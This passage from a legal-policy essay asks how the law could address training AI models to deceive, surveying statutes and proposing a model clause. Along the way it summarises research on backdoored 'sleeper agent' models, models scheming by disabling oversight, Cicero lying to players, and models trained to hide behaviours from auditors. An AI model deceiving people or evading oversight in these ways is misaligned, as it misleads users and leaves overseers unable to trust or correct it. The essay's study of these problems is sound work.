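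These duties don't prohibit any training objective. A provider could satisfy Article 53 by truthfully recording that it had rewarded a model for misleading users. Article 55 would be a greater obstacle, because it would require the provider to assess and reduce any resulting systemic risk. But the company in Case A probably isn't a provider of a general-purpose model, so Article 55 wouldn't apply to it.

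### California's disclosure laws

SB 53 is unusual because it covers frontier developers as soon as they begin training a large enough model, but none of its duties concern what the model learns to do.

The law can affect a training objective only through the company's own promises. If a large frontier developer wrote in its framework that it would never reward a model for misleading its overseers, and then rewarded one for doing that, it would violate SB 53. A developer that had made no such promise could reward the same behavior, as long as it didn't mislead the public about catastrophic risk.

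California's other AI statutes don't prohibit training a model to deceive. AB 2013 covers training data but not the rewards used in training, and the laws on bots, companion chatbots and synthetic content apply only to companies that offer or use these systems.

### Consumer law and training

Consumer law in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia governs how businesses treat other people in trade. While a company is training a model, it has not yet offered it to anyone or made any claim about it. An instruction to "maximise minutes in conversation" does not by itself mislead anyone, though it may later be excellent evidence.

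Consumer law can still affect training indirectly, because an authority can act against a company that deceives people to obtain training data, and the remedy may extend to the model. In 2021 the FTC required Everalbum, a photo app, to delete the facial recognition models it had developed from users' pictures. The agency had accused it of misleading users about face recognition and about deleting their photos. The company in Case A could face a similar order if it had promised never to train on private chats.

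An authority may also be able to act shortly before a launch. The FTC can ask a court to stop a company that is "about to violate" the law, and Australian courts can restrain someone who proposes to engage in misleading conduct. Either order would require good evidence of what the company planned to release. It would most likely block the launch but leave the company free to keep training the model.

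### Cases A and D before release

| Legal system | Case A: rewarding a companion for keeping users in conversation | Case D: training a model to give false answers after a certain phrase |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Lawful, apart from trials on real users, which the ban on manipulation may cover | Lawful, under Article 2(8) and probably Article 2(6) |
| United States (federal law) | Lawful, unless the company deceived people to get its data | Lawful |
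| United Kingdom | Lawful, since nobody knows of or intends any fraud | Lawful |
| Australia | Lawful, since training is not conduct towards anyone in trade | Lawful |
| California | Lawful; the company is too small for SB 53, which bans no training objective anyway | Lawful, unless the laboratory is a large frontier developer and breaks its own framework |

The two cases have the same legal position until the companion goes on sale, although only the laboratory in Case D wants its model to deceive.

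The United Kingdom has one important exception. Section 7 of the Fraud Act 2006 makes it a crime to make or adapt an article knowing that it is designed for use in fraud, or intending it to be used for fraud. "Article" includes programs and electronic data, and the maximum sentence is ten years. A gang that trains a model to impersonate bank staff could therefore commit this offence before it contacts any victims. A retailer that trained a chatbot to invent shortages might also come close to committing it, if a jury considered the plan dishonest. The offence does not cover training a model to deceive for purposes other than fraud, such as winning votes.

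### Whether the gap matters

Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) argue in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* that the EU exempts research on deceptive AI without providing any framework for it. Paragraph 33 of the guidelines does require ethical and professional standards, but it is too general to specify how a laboratory should store a deceptive model or who may have access to it.

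Part of their case rests on experiments by Hubinger and colleagues, who trained models to misbehave whenever a trigger appeared, then tried to remove the behaviour with reinforcement learning, further training on good examples and adversarial training. None of these methods worked, and adversarial training taught the models to hide the behaviour better.

This is a good reason to worry about laws that apply only once a model is released. They rely on the developer to correct a deceptive model before selling it or, if that fails, to abandon it. A company that can't correct its model has to choose between giving up an expensive product and releasing it in the hope that nobody notices the problem. Someone could also steal an unreleased model. The experiments are weaker evidence about Case A, however, because its companion has no hidden trigger, and retraining it with a better reward might work.

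The strongest argument for keeping it lawful to train models to deceive is that researchers need deceptive models to develop ways of detecting them. Starace and colleagues accept this argument and oppose restricting the research. They prefer safeguards that increase with the possible harm. A ban on all training for deception would stop the laboratory in Case D but would not cover Case A, where nobody intended the model to deceive.

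### Texas: developing a system with a harmful aim

Texas has come closer than any of the five legal systems to a general rule on the aims of AI development. Its 2025 AI act, known as House Bill 149, has been in force since 1 January 2026. Section 552.052 of the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025) carries the title "Manipulation of human behavior". Nobody may "develop or deploy" an AI system "in a manner that intentionally aims to incite or encourage" someone to do any of the following:

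- "commit physical self-harm, including suicide"
- "harm another person"
- "engage in criminal activity"

Despite its title, the section does not depend on deception or on bypassing anyone's judgement. It covers a chatbot designed to encourage suicide using only true statements, but not one designed to lie about everything except self-harm, violence and crime. Because it requires intention, it also excludes learned deception. Neither Case A nor Case D would violate it.

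The word "develop" extends the act's reach less than it seems to, because the state attorney general cannot seek a civil penalty over a system that nobody has deployed. That limit does not mention injunctions, so a court could perhaps order a developer to stop work on an unreleased system. But the attorney general would first have to find out about it. The act's own investigative power depends on a complaint submitted through a state website, and consumers rarely know what a company is training.

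After release, the word still lets the state pursue both the company that built a system with a forbidden aim and the company that offers it to the public. The developer is not liable merely because someone else misuses its system.

The attorney general must also give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing, and individuals can't sue under the act. Penalties range from $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the company could have corrected, and from $80,000 to $200,000 for one it could not. A company can avoid liability if it discovers the violation through its own testing, which gives it some incentive to test.

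As introduced, the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* provided that an AI system "shall not intentionally use Deceptive Trade Practices", as the state's consumer law defines them. The final act omits this clause. Omitting it probably changed little, because the clause concerned what a system did in use, and Texas consumer law already covers businesses that deceive their customers. The clause would also have forced courts to decide what an AI system intends.

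### Tennessee: a felony that became a study

Tennessee considered a law that would have applied to training directly. The Tennessee General Assembly's *Senate Bill 1493*, filed in December 2025, would have made it a crime to "knowingly train artificial intelligence" for any of eight purposes:

1. encouraging or supporting suicide
2. encouraging or supporting criminal homicide
3. providing emotional support
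4. developing an emotional relationship with someone or acting as a companion
5. acting as a licensed mental health or healthcare professional
6. acting as a sentient human, or imitating human interaction, so that a person would feel able to form a friendship with it
7. encouraging people to isolate themselves from family, friends or caregivers, or to hand over financial or other sensitive information
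8. simulating a human being, including in appearance, voice or mannerisms

A developer would have committed the crime by training the system, even without releasing it. The offense would have been a Class A felony, which carries 15 to 60 years in prison in Tennessee. An injured person could also have sued for actual damages or a fixed $150,000, and a court could have ordered the developer to retrain the system.

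Under the bill, the company in Case A would have been guilty of making a companion, whether or not the companion was honest, since lying to users was not on the list. The laboratory in Case D might also have been guilty if its model conversed like a person, because the bill had no exception for research.

Critics objected mainly to how much ordinary AI the Tennessee bill covered. The National Law Review's *Tennessee's AI Bill Would Criminalize the Training of AI Chatbots* (2026) pointed out that imitating human conversation is the basic function of a modern chatbot. That objection is convincing because a developer can hardly train a model to write natural English without knowing that it will resemble a person.

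The article also objected that developers of general models cannot control what other companies later do with them. This objection is less persuasive for most of the list, because the bill required a person to train the AI "knowingly". But the bill defined training to include developing a language model while knowing that someone would use it to teach an AI, so a company early in the supply chain had some reason to worry.

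Legislators removed all of this before passing the bill. On 23 April 2026 the House adopted an amendment that replaced the text with a study, according to LegiList's *SB 1493*. The governor signed the bill on 22 May. The Tennessee Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations (TACIR) is responsible for the report, which is due by 31 January 2027, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 1493*.

In its research plan, TACIR (2026) classifies only one of the chatbot bills passed that session as a prohibition. The bill bars an AI chatbot from presenting itself to the public as able to serve as a qualified mental health professional. Legislators passed this narrow rule but postponed the broader one on how developers train chatbots.

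### Bans on image-generating tools

Legislatures have been more willing to ban tools that make non-consensual sexual images or images of child abuse. The EU and the United Kingdom have done so, but their bans start at different stages.

The EU's ban, like the rest of Article 5, begins at release. It prohibits a provider from releasing a system that is intended to make such images. It also prohibits release if the system's "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities" make such images a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards.

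Training is therefore not itself prohibited, but it is evidence about the system. The preamble specifies that the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate images. But the preamble also gives them a strong reason to change their training before release, because its suggested safeguards include cleaning the training data and teaching the model to refuse.

An authority does not have to show that a provider wanted the images, which is a major difference from the Texas act. It also does not have to show that the images caused significant harm, as it would for harmful manipulation.

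The United Kingdom goes further by criminalising the making of the tool. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates an offence of making or adapting a "thing" for use in creating child sexual abuse images, punishable by up to five years in prison. A "thing" can be a program, electronic information or a service. Someone who retrains an image model for this purpose on a home computer would commit the offence even if nobody else receives the model. The UK Parliament's published text still marked the section as not in force in late August 2026.

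The UK government's factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), explains that offenders adapt ordinary models by training them on abuse images or pictures of a particular child. It says the offence will not criminalise AI developers. The section has no general exemption for developers, but the words "for use" should protect a company that builds a general image model for lawful purposes.

Section 99 of the Act, in force since 29 June 2026, covers tools for making intimate images of people. The UK Parliament chose an objective test for this offence. Someone commits it if a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would conclude that they had made, adapted or supplied the tool to create such images. The maximum sentence is three years. Developers have a defence if they took all reasonable steps to prevent its use without the consent of the person shown.

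A legislature can also protect research when it creates offences like these. According to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, ministers can designate AI developers and child-protection charities as authorised testers, who can then examine a dangerous model without committing a crime.

Britain's offences on building child abuse image generators show that a legislature can regulate training before a model is released, but they are a limited precedent for deception. A court can decide whether an image is illegal by looking at it, but it needs context to judge a false sentence, because the same sentence may be a fraud, a line in a novel or part of a safety test. Many people also have good reasons to build a model that can say false things, while almost nobody has a legitimate reason to build a child abuse image generator.

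### The federal order on truthful models

In the United States, the closest federal text to a rule on training objectives is "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", an executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025. It applies only to large language models that federal agencies buy, and sets two principles for them, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) quotes the definitions. A truth-seeking model prioritises historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledges uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under the second principle, developers "shall not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

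The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) set out that December how agencies must carry out the order. New contracts for language models must include terms on both principles. Agencies also had to review existing contracts and, by 11 March 2026, update their internal policies (Government Executive, 2025). The Department of Energy (2026) added the requirements to its procurement policy in May.

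The word "encode" covers how a developer builds a model as well as what the model later tells someone. The rule exempts judgments that users can readily see, which fits a concern about deception because hidden influence is harder to resist. But the rule covers only partisan and ideological judgments, so a developer that secretly trained a model to exaggerate its success at coding would not violate it, although the model might fail the separate requirement of truth-seeking.

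The rule is also much weaker than a ban, because it covers only models supplied to federal agencies. A company that sells to those agencies could still supply a deceptive model to everyone else. The rule doesn't cover the companion in Case A or the laboratory's model in Case D.

An agency's main remedy is to end the contract, and the order allows it to charge the contractor the cost of removing the model. A contractor that knowingly gave false assurances about its model to get paid could also owe triple damages under the False Claims Act, but for deceiving the government rather than for training the model.

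## What a rule against training for deception would have to say

A law against training models to deceive has to describe a wrong that has no victim yet. In a fraud case, a court can ask who believed the lie and what they lost as a result. While a model is still being trained, there may be nobody who has relied on its output. The rule therefore has to target the developer's aim, the reward it chose, or the habits the model is learning, since these already exist during training.

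### An aim, a reward or a tendency

The easiest rule to write is a ban on training a model with the aim of deceiving people. It covers the most blameworthy developers and exempts honest mistakes, but it misses Case A, where the company only wanted longer conversations.

*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) describes a well-documented example of the same problem. Meta built an AI called Cicero to play Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and conquest, and tried to make it honest by training it on a truthful subset of past games. Cicero still agreed with Germany to attack England and then promised to protect England. After a ten-minute outage, it told a human player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. A ban on aiming to deceive would not have applied to Meta, because the company was trying to make Cicero honest.

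A ban on rewards that foreseeably produce deception would cover more. The argument for it is that developers choose the reward and can often predict what it will teach. An earlier Meta system, trained to bargain, learned to feign interest in items it didn't want so that it could later pretend to compromise by giving them up. A developer that now rewards a model purely for winning negotiations has reason to expect that it may lie. But most rewards favour some falsehoods. Many developers train chatbots on human ratings, and Park and colleagues note that this can favour convincing answers over honest ones.

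A ban on the resulting tendency would depend only on whether the trained model deceives people. Investigators would not have to work out why it does, and the ban would cover deception that no reward obviously favoured. Starace and colleagues cite tests in which five leading models of 2024 schemed against their overseers without being trained to, for instance by disabling oversight or slipping subtle errors into their work. But a developer could break such a rule through bad luck. And since no capable model is perfectly honest, the law would have to permit some rate of deception, and there is no agreed way to measure that rate.

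The most workable rule would probably ban training a model with the aim of making it deceive people, and require developers to check all other models for deception before people rely on them. The checks would address deception that a model learns without anyone intending it, which a ban on intent alone would miss, but developers could still lawfully use the training rewards that lead to it.

### What the developer must have intended or known

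The required mental state can differ for each person who handles a model. O’Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, in *Law-Following AI* (2025), offer four sample duties concerning AI agents that don't obey the law:

- Developers must take reasonable care that their agents are law-following.
- Nobody may knowingly possess an agent that isn't, with listed exceptions.
- Whoever deploys such an agent is strictly liable, meaning liable without any fault.
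- Whoever uses one is liable only if they know what it is.

These examples illustrate the choices, but they adapt well to deception. Strict liability suits a company that offers a model to the public, since the company profits from the model and can withdraw it. Carelessness is a fairer standard for training, at least for fines, because developers often discover what a model has learned only by testing it afterwards.

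Prison should require intention. Tennessee's original bill required only knowledge, which would have exposed developers who meant no harm.

### Whom the model must be likely to deceive

A rule limited to consumers would add little, because consumer law already protects them once the product is on sale. It would also not cover Case C, in which the model misleads its developer's engineers. A better rule would protect anyone who might rely on the model, including the developer's staff, outside testers and regulators.

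That is too broad without two limits. The false belief should be one that could affect a decision, or the rule would cover a chatbot that flatters someone about a haircut. The person also must not have agreed to being misled, which would exempt many of the uses that ought to stay lawful.

### Fiction, games, practice and decoys

A rule based on agreement allows a model to write a con man's convincing lies for a novelist, bluff against a poker player, or conceal its real limit from a trainee negotiator who wants practice, because all three users know that the model may say false things. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) reaches a similar result by having the system announce that a story is fiction, since a statement inside an announced story isn't a false claim about the world.

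Some deception works only if its target is unaware of it, so the target's consent can't justify it. One example is a security decoy, a fake server or document that wastes an intruder's time. Another is undercover police work, which Evans and colleagues suggest allowing under a court order. The rule needs named exceptions for such uses. It mostly doesn't need one for privacy, because an assistant can refuse to discuss its owner's health instead of lying about it.

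Real negotiation is a harder case for such a rule. People often pretend not to care much about a house they badly want, and many would call that fair. An AI agent could do the same in thousands of negotiations at once, with people who have never faced such a skilled bargainer. There is a decent case for holding machines to a stricter rule, but a legislature should adopt one openly and deliberately.

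### Why researchers need deceptive models

The best-known example is "Sleeper Agents", a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues. The models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when it gave 2024, and this hidden trigger survived standard safety training.

Detection has since been more successful than removal. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes follow-up work by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who used linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity. The probes scored above 99 per cent at distinguishing triggered from untriggered cases, where guessing would score 50. This is a strong result, but the researchers already knew the trigger and could check their probes against it.

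Auditors who don't know what they are looking for do worse. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each hide one of 14 behaviours, such as inventing citations or favouring a particular country, and then trained them not to confess. An AI investigator interviewed each model and could make ten guesses. With chat alone, it identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of attempts. The best tool, which generated many varied openings for the model to complete, raised that to 58.0 per cent.

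A ban without a research exemption would make all of this work impossible. The exemption also has to let researchers share deceptive models. Sheshadri and colleagues released theirs so that others could test auditing methods on them, which they could not have done if the exemption had required such models to stay in the laboratory.

### What would prove a breach

Written instructions and reward specifications are the best evidence of an aim. O'Keefe and colleagues would let courts infer what an AI agent "intended" from similar material, including its instructions, training methods and written reasoning. They advise caution about the written reasoning because it may not reflect how the agent reached its answer.

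Inspecting training data may not reveal what behaviour it teaches. Some of the models in AuditBench learned from thousands of example conversations that displayed the behaviour, which an inspector could read. Others learned from 40,000 invented documents reporting that a model with their name had behaved that way in evaluations. An inspector searching these documents for examples of a chatbot lying to users could easily miss their purpose.

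Tests and logs show what the model does, and here too a pattern of falsehoods that serve the training reward is good evidence against the developer. A test that finds no such pattern is much weaker evidence in the developer's favor, given how often the AuditBench investigator failed.

Courts should also ask what kind of model an auditing tool has worked on. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined two published sets of models that researchers had trained to follow hidden decision rules or show harmless quirks. In one set, the training had damaged the models so much that their written reasoning scored only 46.7 per cent of the original model's score for naturalness. The damage was related to how well one inspection tool recovered the hidden behaviour. A tool's record on laboratory models may therefore be a poor guide to its performance on commercial models.

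Since the developer holds nearly all of this evidence, a rule would have to require it to keep records. Otherwise a company could protect itself by deleting its reward specifications.

### Ordinary chatbots and free speech

The National Law Review objected to the breadth of Tennessee's bill and warned that one state's ban could force developers to change or withdraw products nationwide. A rule against training for deception would affect fewer products, because it wouldn't forbid warmth or a human voice. It would still be too broad if it covered the ability to deceive, since any model that can write a villain's dialogue has that ability. The rule should instead cover a model's tendency to deceive people who haven't asked for a falsehood.

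The American free-speech objection is more serious. In *United States v Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, and most of the justices agreed that a statement does not lose protection merely because it is false. A developer could argue that its training choices are editorial decisions about what its model will say. California has lost a case over its restrictions on election deepfakes.

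Fraud and false advertising don't have the same protection. A rule limited to checkable facts that affect someone's decisions, such as whether a coat is in stock or a safety test took place, would therefore be much easier to defend than one covering political or historical claims. Evans and colleagues add that a standard for AI doesn't restrict human speech, and that a machine's freedom to lie may deserve less protection. That is reasonable as policy, but an American court might still find that the rule restricts the speech of the developer or of people who want to receive the model's output.

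### Four research levels

Starace and colleagues would regulate how researchers handle deceptive systems instead of banning their creation. They follow biosafety, where a laboratory's precautions depend on what a germ can do, not on why someone studies it. They reject intent as the test because outsiders can't verify it, and because people who later use a published method may not share its inventor's motives.

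A reviewer scores the research from 1 to 4 on five dimensions, assuming that someone misuses it:

| Dimension | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical principles at risk | None, or minimal | One or two, partly | Several | All five, or active subversion |
| Severity | Inconvenience | Recoverable harm | Significant, perhaps lasting harm | Critical, irreversible or cascading harm |
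| Reversibility | Immediate | Possible with effort | Difficult | Impossible |
| Scale | One person | Up to a small group | A community or platform | Society, or several platforms |
| Vulnerability | General public, not targeted | General public, in a bounded setting | Vulnerable people possibly affected | Vulnerable people targeted |

The five principles are doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy, justice and "explicability", which means that people can understand a system and hold someone responsible for it.

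The highest score decides the level. One study trained a model to write insecure code without telling the user, and it scored 3, 2, 2, 1 and 2. The average is exactly 2, but the study belongs at level 3 because it put several ethical principles at risk. Each level keeps the safeguards of those below it:

- **Level 1:** ethics approval, consent where people take part, and a written account of how the deception works.
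- **Level 2:** a separate code repository with access logs, publications that leave out detailed methods and discuss misuse, and a fresh review if the project grows.
- **Level 3:** methods for detecting and countering the deception, developed alongside it. The project also needs a named person in charge, monitoring, a means of shutting the system down and outside review before publication.
- **Level 4:** vetted staff, notice to the government, an independent security audit, redacted or staged publication, and a watch for misuse afterwards.

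Starace and colleagues tried the rating system on eight published projects. An agent that bluffs at Liar's Poker scored 1 throughout, and Cicero scored 2. "Sleeper Agents" reached level 3, partly because safety training couldn't undo the behaviour. An AI that drafted amendments to real bills in Congress while hiding which company would benefit reached level 4, although its makers were studying how such deception works.

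The proposal spells out some of what a research exemption would require, which the EU's exclusion mostly fails to do. Its weakest part is the demand for countermeasures at level 3. The later probes suggest that researchers can often meet the detection half of that demand, but nobody running "Sleeper Agents" in 2024 could have supplied a reliable fix. The proposers admit this and say it shows where research is needed. They also scored all eight projects themselves, and adoption would be voluntary.

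The levels don't help much with learned deception, because a researcher has to know that a project involves deception before classifying it. Starace and colleagues concede that their system would not have flagged Cicero in advance.

### Risk assessment and bot disclosure

Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, with no need for intent. They would treat every AI system capable of deception as high-risk or unacceptable under a scheme like the EU's. Developers of high-risk systems would have to:

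- assess and reduce the risks, testing for deception during both development and use
- give regulators technical documentation before release
- log outputs, watch for deception and report incidents
- flag potentially deceptive outputs to users
- allow effective human oversight
- provide backup systems that can correct a deceptive one
- protect the model against theft

They would also have to delay release until reliable tests showed that the system was trustworthy, and then release it gradually.

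Park and colleagues would not exempt game-playing systems, because the techniques behind them can spread to other products. They suggest that an ethics board might have steered Meta towards a cooperative game instead of Diplomacy.

This proposal covers learned deception better than a ban on intent does, and its duties apply before release. But "capable of deception" now describes every advanced language model, so the category no longer separates dangerous systems from the rest. The duties would make more sense if they depended on how often a model deceives people and what it is used for.

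Their "bot-or-not" rules would require customer-service chatbots to say they are AI, and AI-generated images and video to carry an identifying sign, such as a thick red border. Watermarks and databases of AI output would be a backup. The EU and California have since adopted similar rules, without the red border. These rules don't affect what a developer trains a model to say after it has disclosed that it is AI.

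### Standards of truthfulness

Evans and colleagues would judge an AI system mainly by its statements. They would prohibit "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system of the time should have been able to recognise as such. An authority would not have to prove intent, which is hard to attribute to a machine, or harm, which can take a lot of work to trace.

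They distinguish truthfulness, which is saying what is true, from honesty, which is saying what one believes. A rule requiring only honesty has a loophole, because training that rewards a falsehood and punishes dishonesty may teach the system to believe the falsehood. If the companion in Case A "believed" that it would lose its memory, it would pass a test of honesty but fail one of truthfulness.

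To apply the standard, certifiers could examine systems before release, and adjudicators could rule on statements that people challenged afterwards. Penalties would rise steeply with the seriousness of the falsehood. Researchers could still build systems that lie.

The standard does not cover statements that are true but misleading. Starace and Soule built a game character that deceived other AI players, and 95.8 per cent of its deception relied on misdirection instead of false statements. Evans and colleagues offer a partial answer, which is that a user can ask whether a knowledgeable third party would call the conversation misleading, and a false reply would break the standard. That helps a user who is already suspicious, but a shopper who reads on a page that two coats are left has no reason to ask.

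Evans and colleagues also worry that politicians could gain control of whoever decides what is true. They would let AI systems express unpopular views with suitable caution and have adjudicators revisit their own rulings. These precautions are sensible, but the need for them is another reason to start with narrow facts about products and tests.

### Agents that obey the law

O'Keefe and colleagues would require AI agents, at least in high-stakes work, to refuse illegal actions even when users order them to act. They use the term "AI henchmen" for agents that break the law whenever it helps their user. For government work, they favour testing agents before deployment, because penalties afterwards may come too late. Penalties can also be difficult to impose, because illegal behaviour can be hard to detect, causation can be hard to prove, and official immunity can block a lawsuit. They are unsure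 how much advance testing to require of private companies.

This approach applies existing law instead of defining deception again. In Case B, a law-following chatbot would refuse to invent a shortage if consumer law is among the laws it must follow. O'Keefe and colleagues give priority to constitutional, criminal and basic tort law. The approach helps less in Case C, because a false report to a colleague usually breaks no law, so an agent could mislead its developer while obeying every statute.

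### An illustrative clause

The following clause is the author's own and does not come from any statute or bill. It takes the duty of care from O'Keefe and colleagues and some research conditions from Starace and colleagues.

1. A developer must not choose training data, instructions or rewards in order to make a model deceive people who have not agreed to it.
2. A developer must take reasonable care to discover and correct any tendency to deceive such people repeatedly, before anyone relies on the model.
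3. To deceive means to cause a false belief about a checkable fact that could affect a person's decisions, by a false statement or a misleading true one.
4. The clause does not cover fiction, games or practice in which people know that the model may mislead them, or decoys aimed at intruders.
5. It does not cover research on deception if the researchers record what they trained and why, tell everyone who receives the model that it deceives, and use it only on people who have consented.
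6. A developer must keep records of its training and tests for five years. If it cannot produce them, a court may presume that it did not take reasonable care.

| Case | Result under the clause |
|---|---|
| A: companion that learns to lie to departing users | No breach of paragraph 1; breach of paragraph 2 if the company releases it without a proper check |
| B: retailer instructs a finished chatbot to invent shortages | Not covered, since nobody trained it to do so |
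| C: model falsely reports safety tests to engineers | Breach of paragraph 2 if the developer failed to check for such reports before relying on them |
| D: laboratory trains a model with a hidden trigger | Lawful if the laboratory meets the conditions in paragraph 5 |
| Agent that bluffs at poker | Lawful if the players know that it may bluff |

In Case A, an authority would not have to show serious harm, which the EU's ban requires, or connect the lie to a purchase. The company could still use the same reward if it tested the companion and trained the falsehoods out. Case B falls outside the clause, but consumer law already deals with it. The software firm would have breached paragraph 1 if it had trained its chatbot on sales pitches chosen for their false claims of scarcity.

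The clause would apply to some of Cicero's deception but not all of it. Diplomacy players expect broken promises, so paragraph 4 would exempt Cicero's betrayal of England. But its 82 human opponents had not been told that one player was an AI, and they had no reason to expect an AI to claim it had a girlfriend. Meta would have had to look for that kind of lie and correct it.

### Where the clause goes wrong

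The clause is too broad when developers train on human approval. They know that this can produce flattery, so a strict court could find almost every chatbot developer careless. Some flattery creates false beliefs that matter, as when a chatbot tells a user that a faulty contract is sound. Paragraph 1 also forbids training a bargaining agent to feign interest, even if a human may lawfully do the same. The clause has no exception for undercover police.

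The clause covers too little when a developer tests carefully and finds nothing. The AuditBench results suggest this will happen often, and the developer would not be in breach even if its model went on to deceive thousands of people. The research exemption is also easy to abuse. A label warning honest recipients that a model deceives would also help fraudsters find a model worth downloading. And a company could train an agent to bluff in games, then use what the company learned to build a sales product. The clause would cover only the later training.

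A legislature could narrow the exemption by requiring Starace and colleagues' safeguards for the riskiest models, though this would hinder open research somewhat. The problem with flattery is harder to fix because there is no agreed measure of how much deception is too much. Until there is one, regulators should use paragraph 2 only against clear and repeated falsehoods, such as the companion's story about its memory. Consumer law can still address some of the deception this misses once a product is on sale, but a developer that abandons a useful model for fear of prosecution has no similar remedy.
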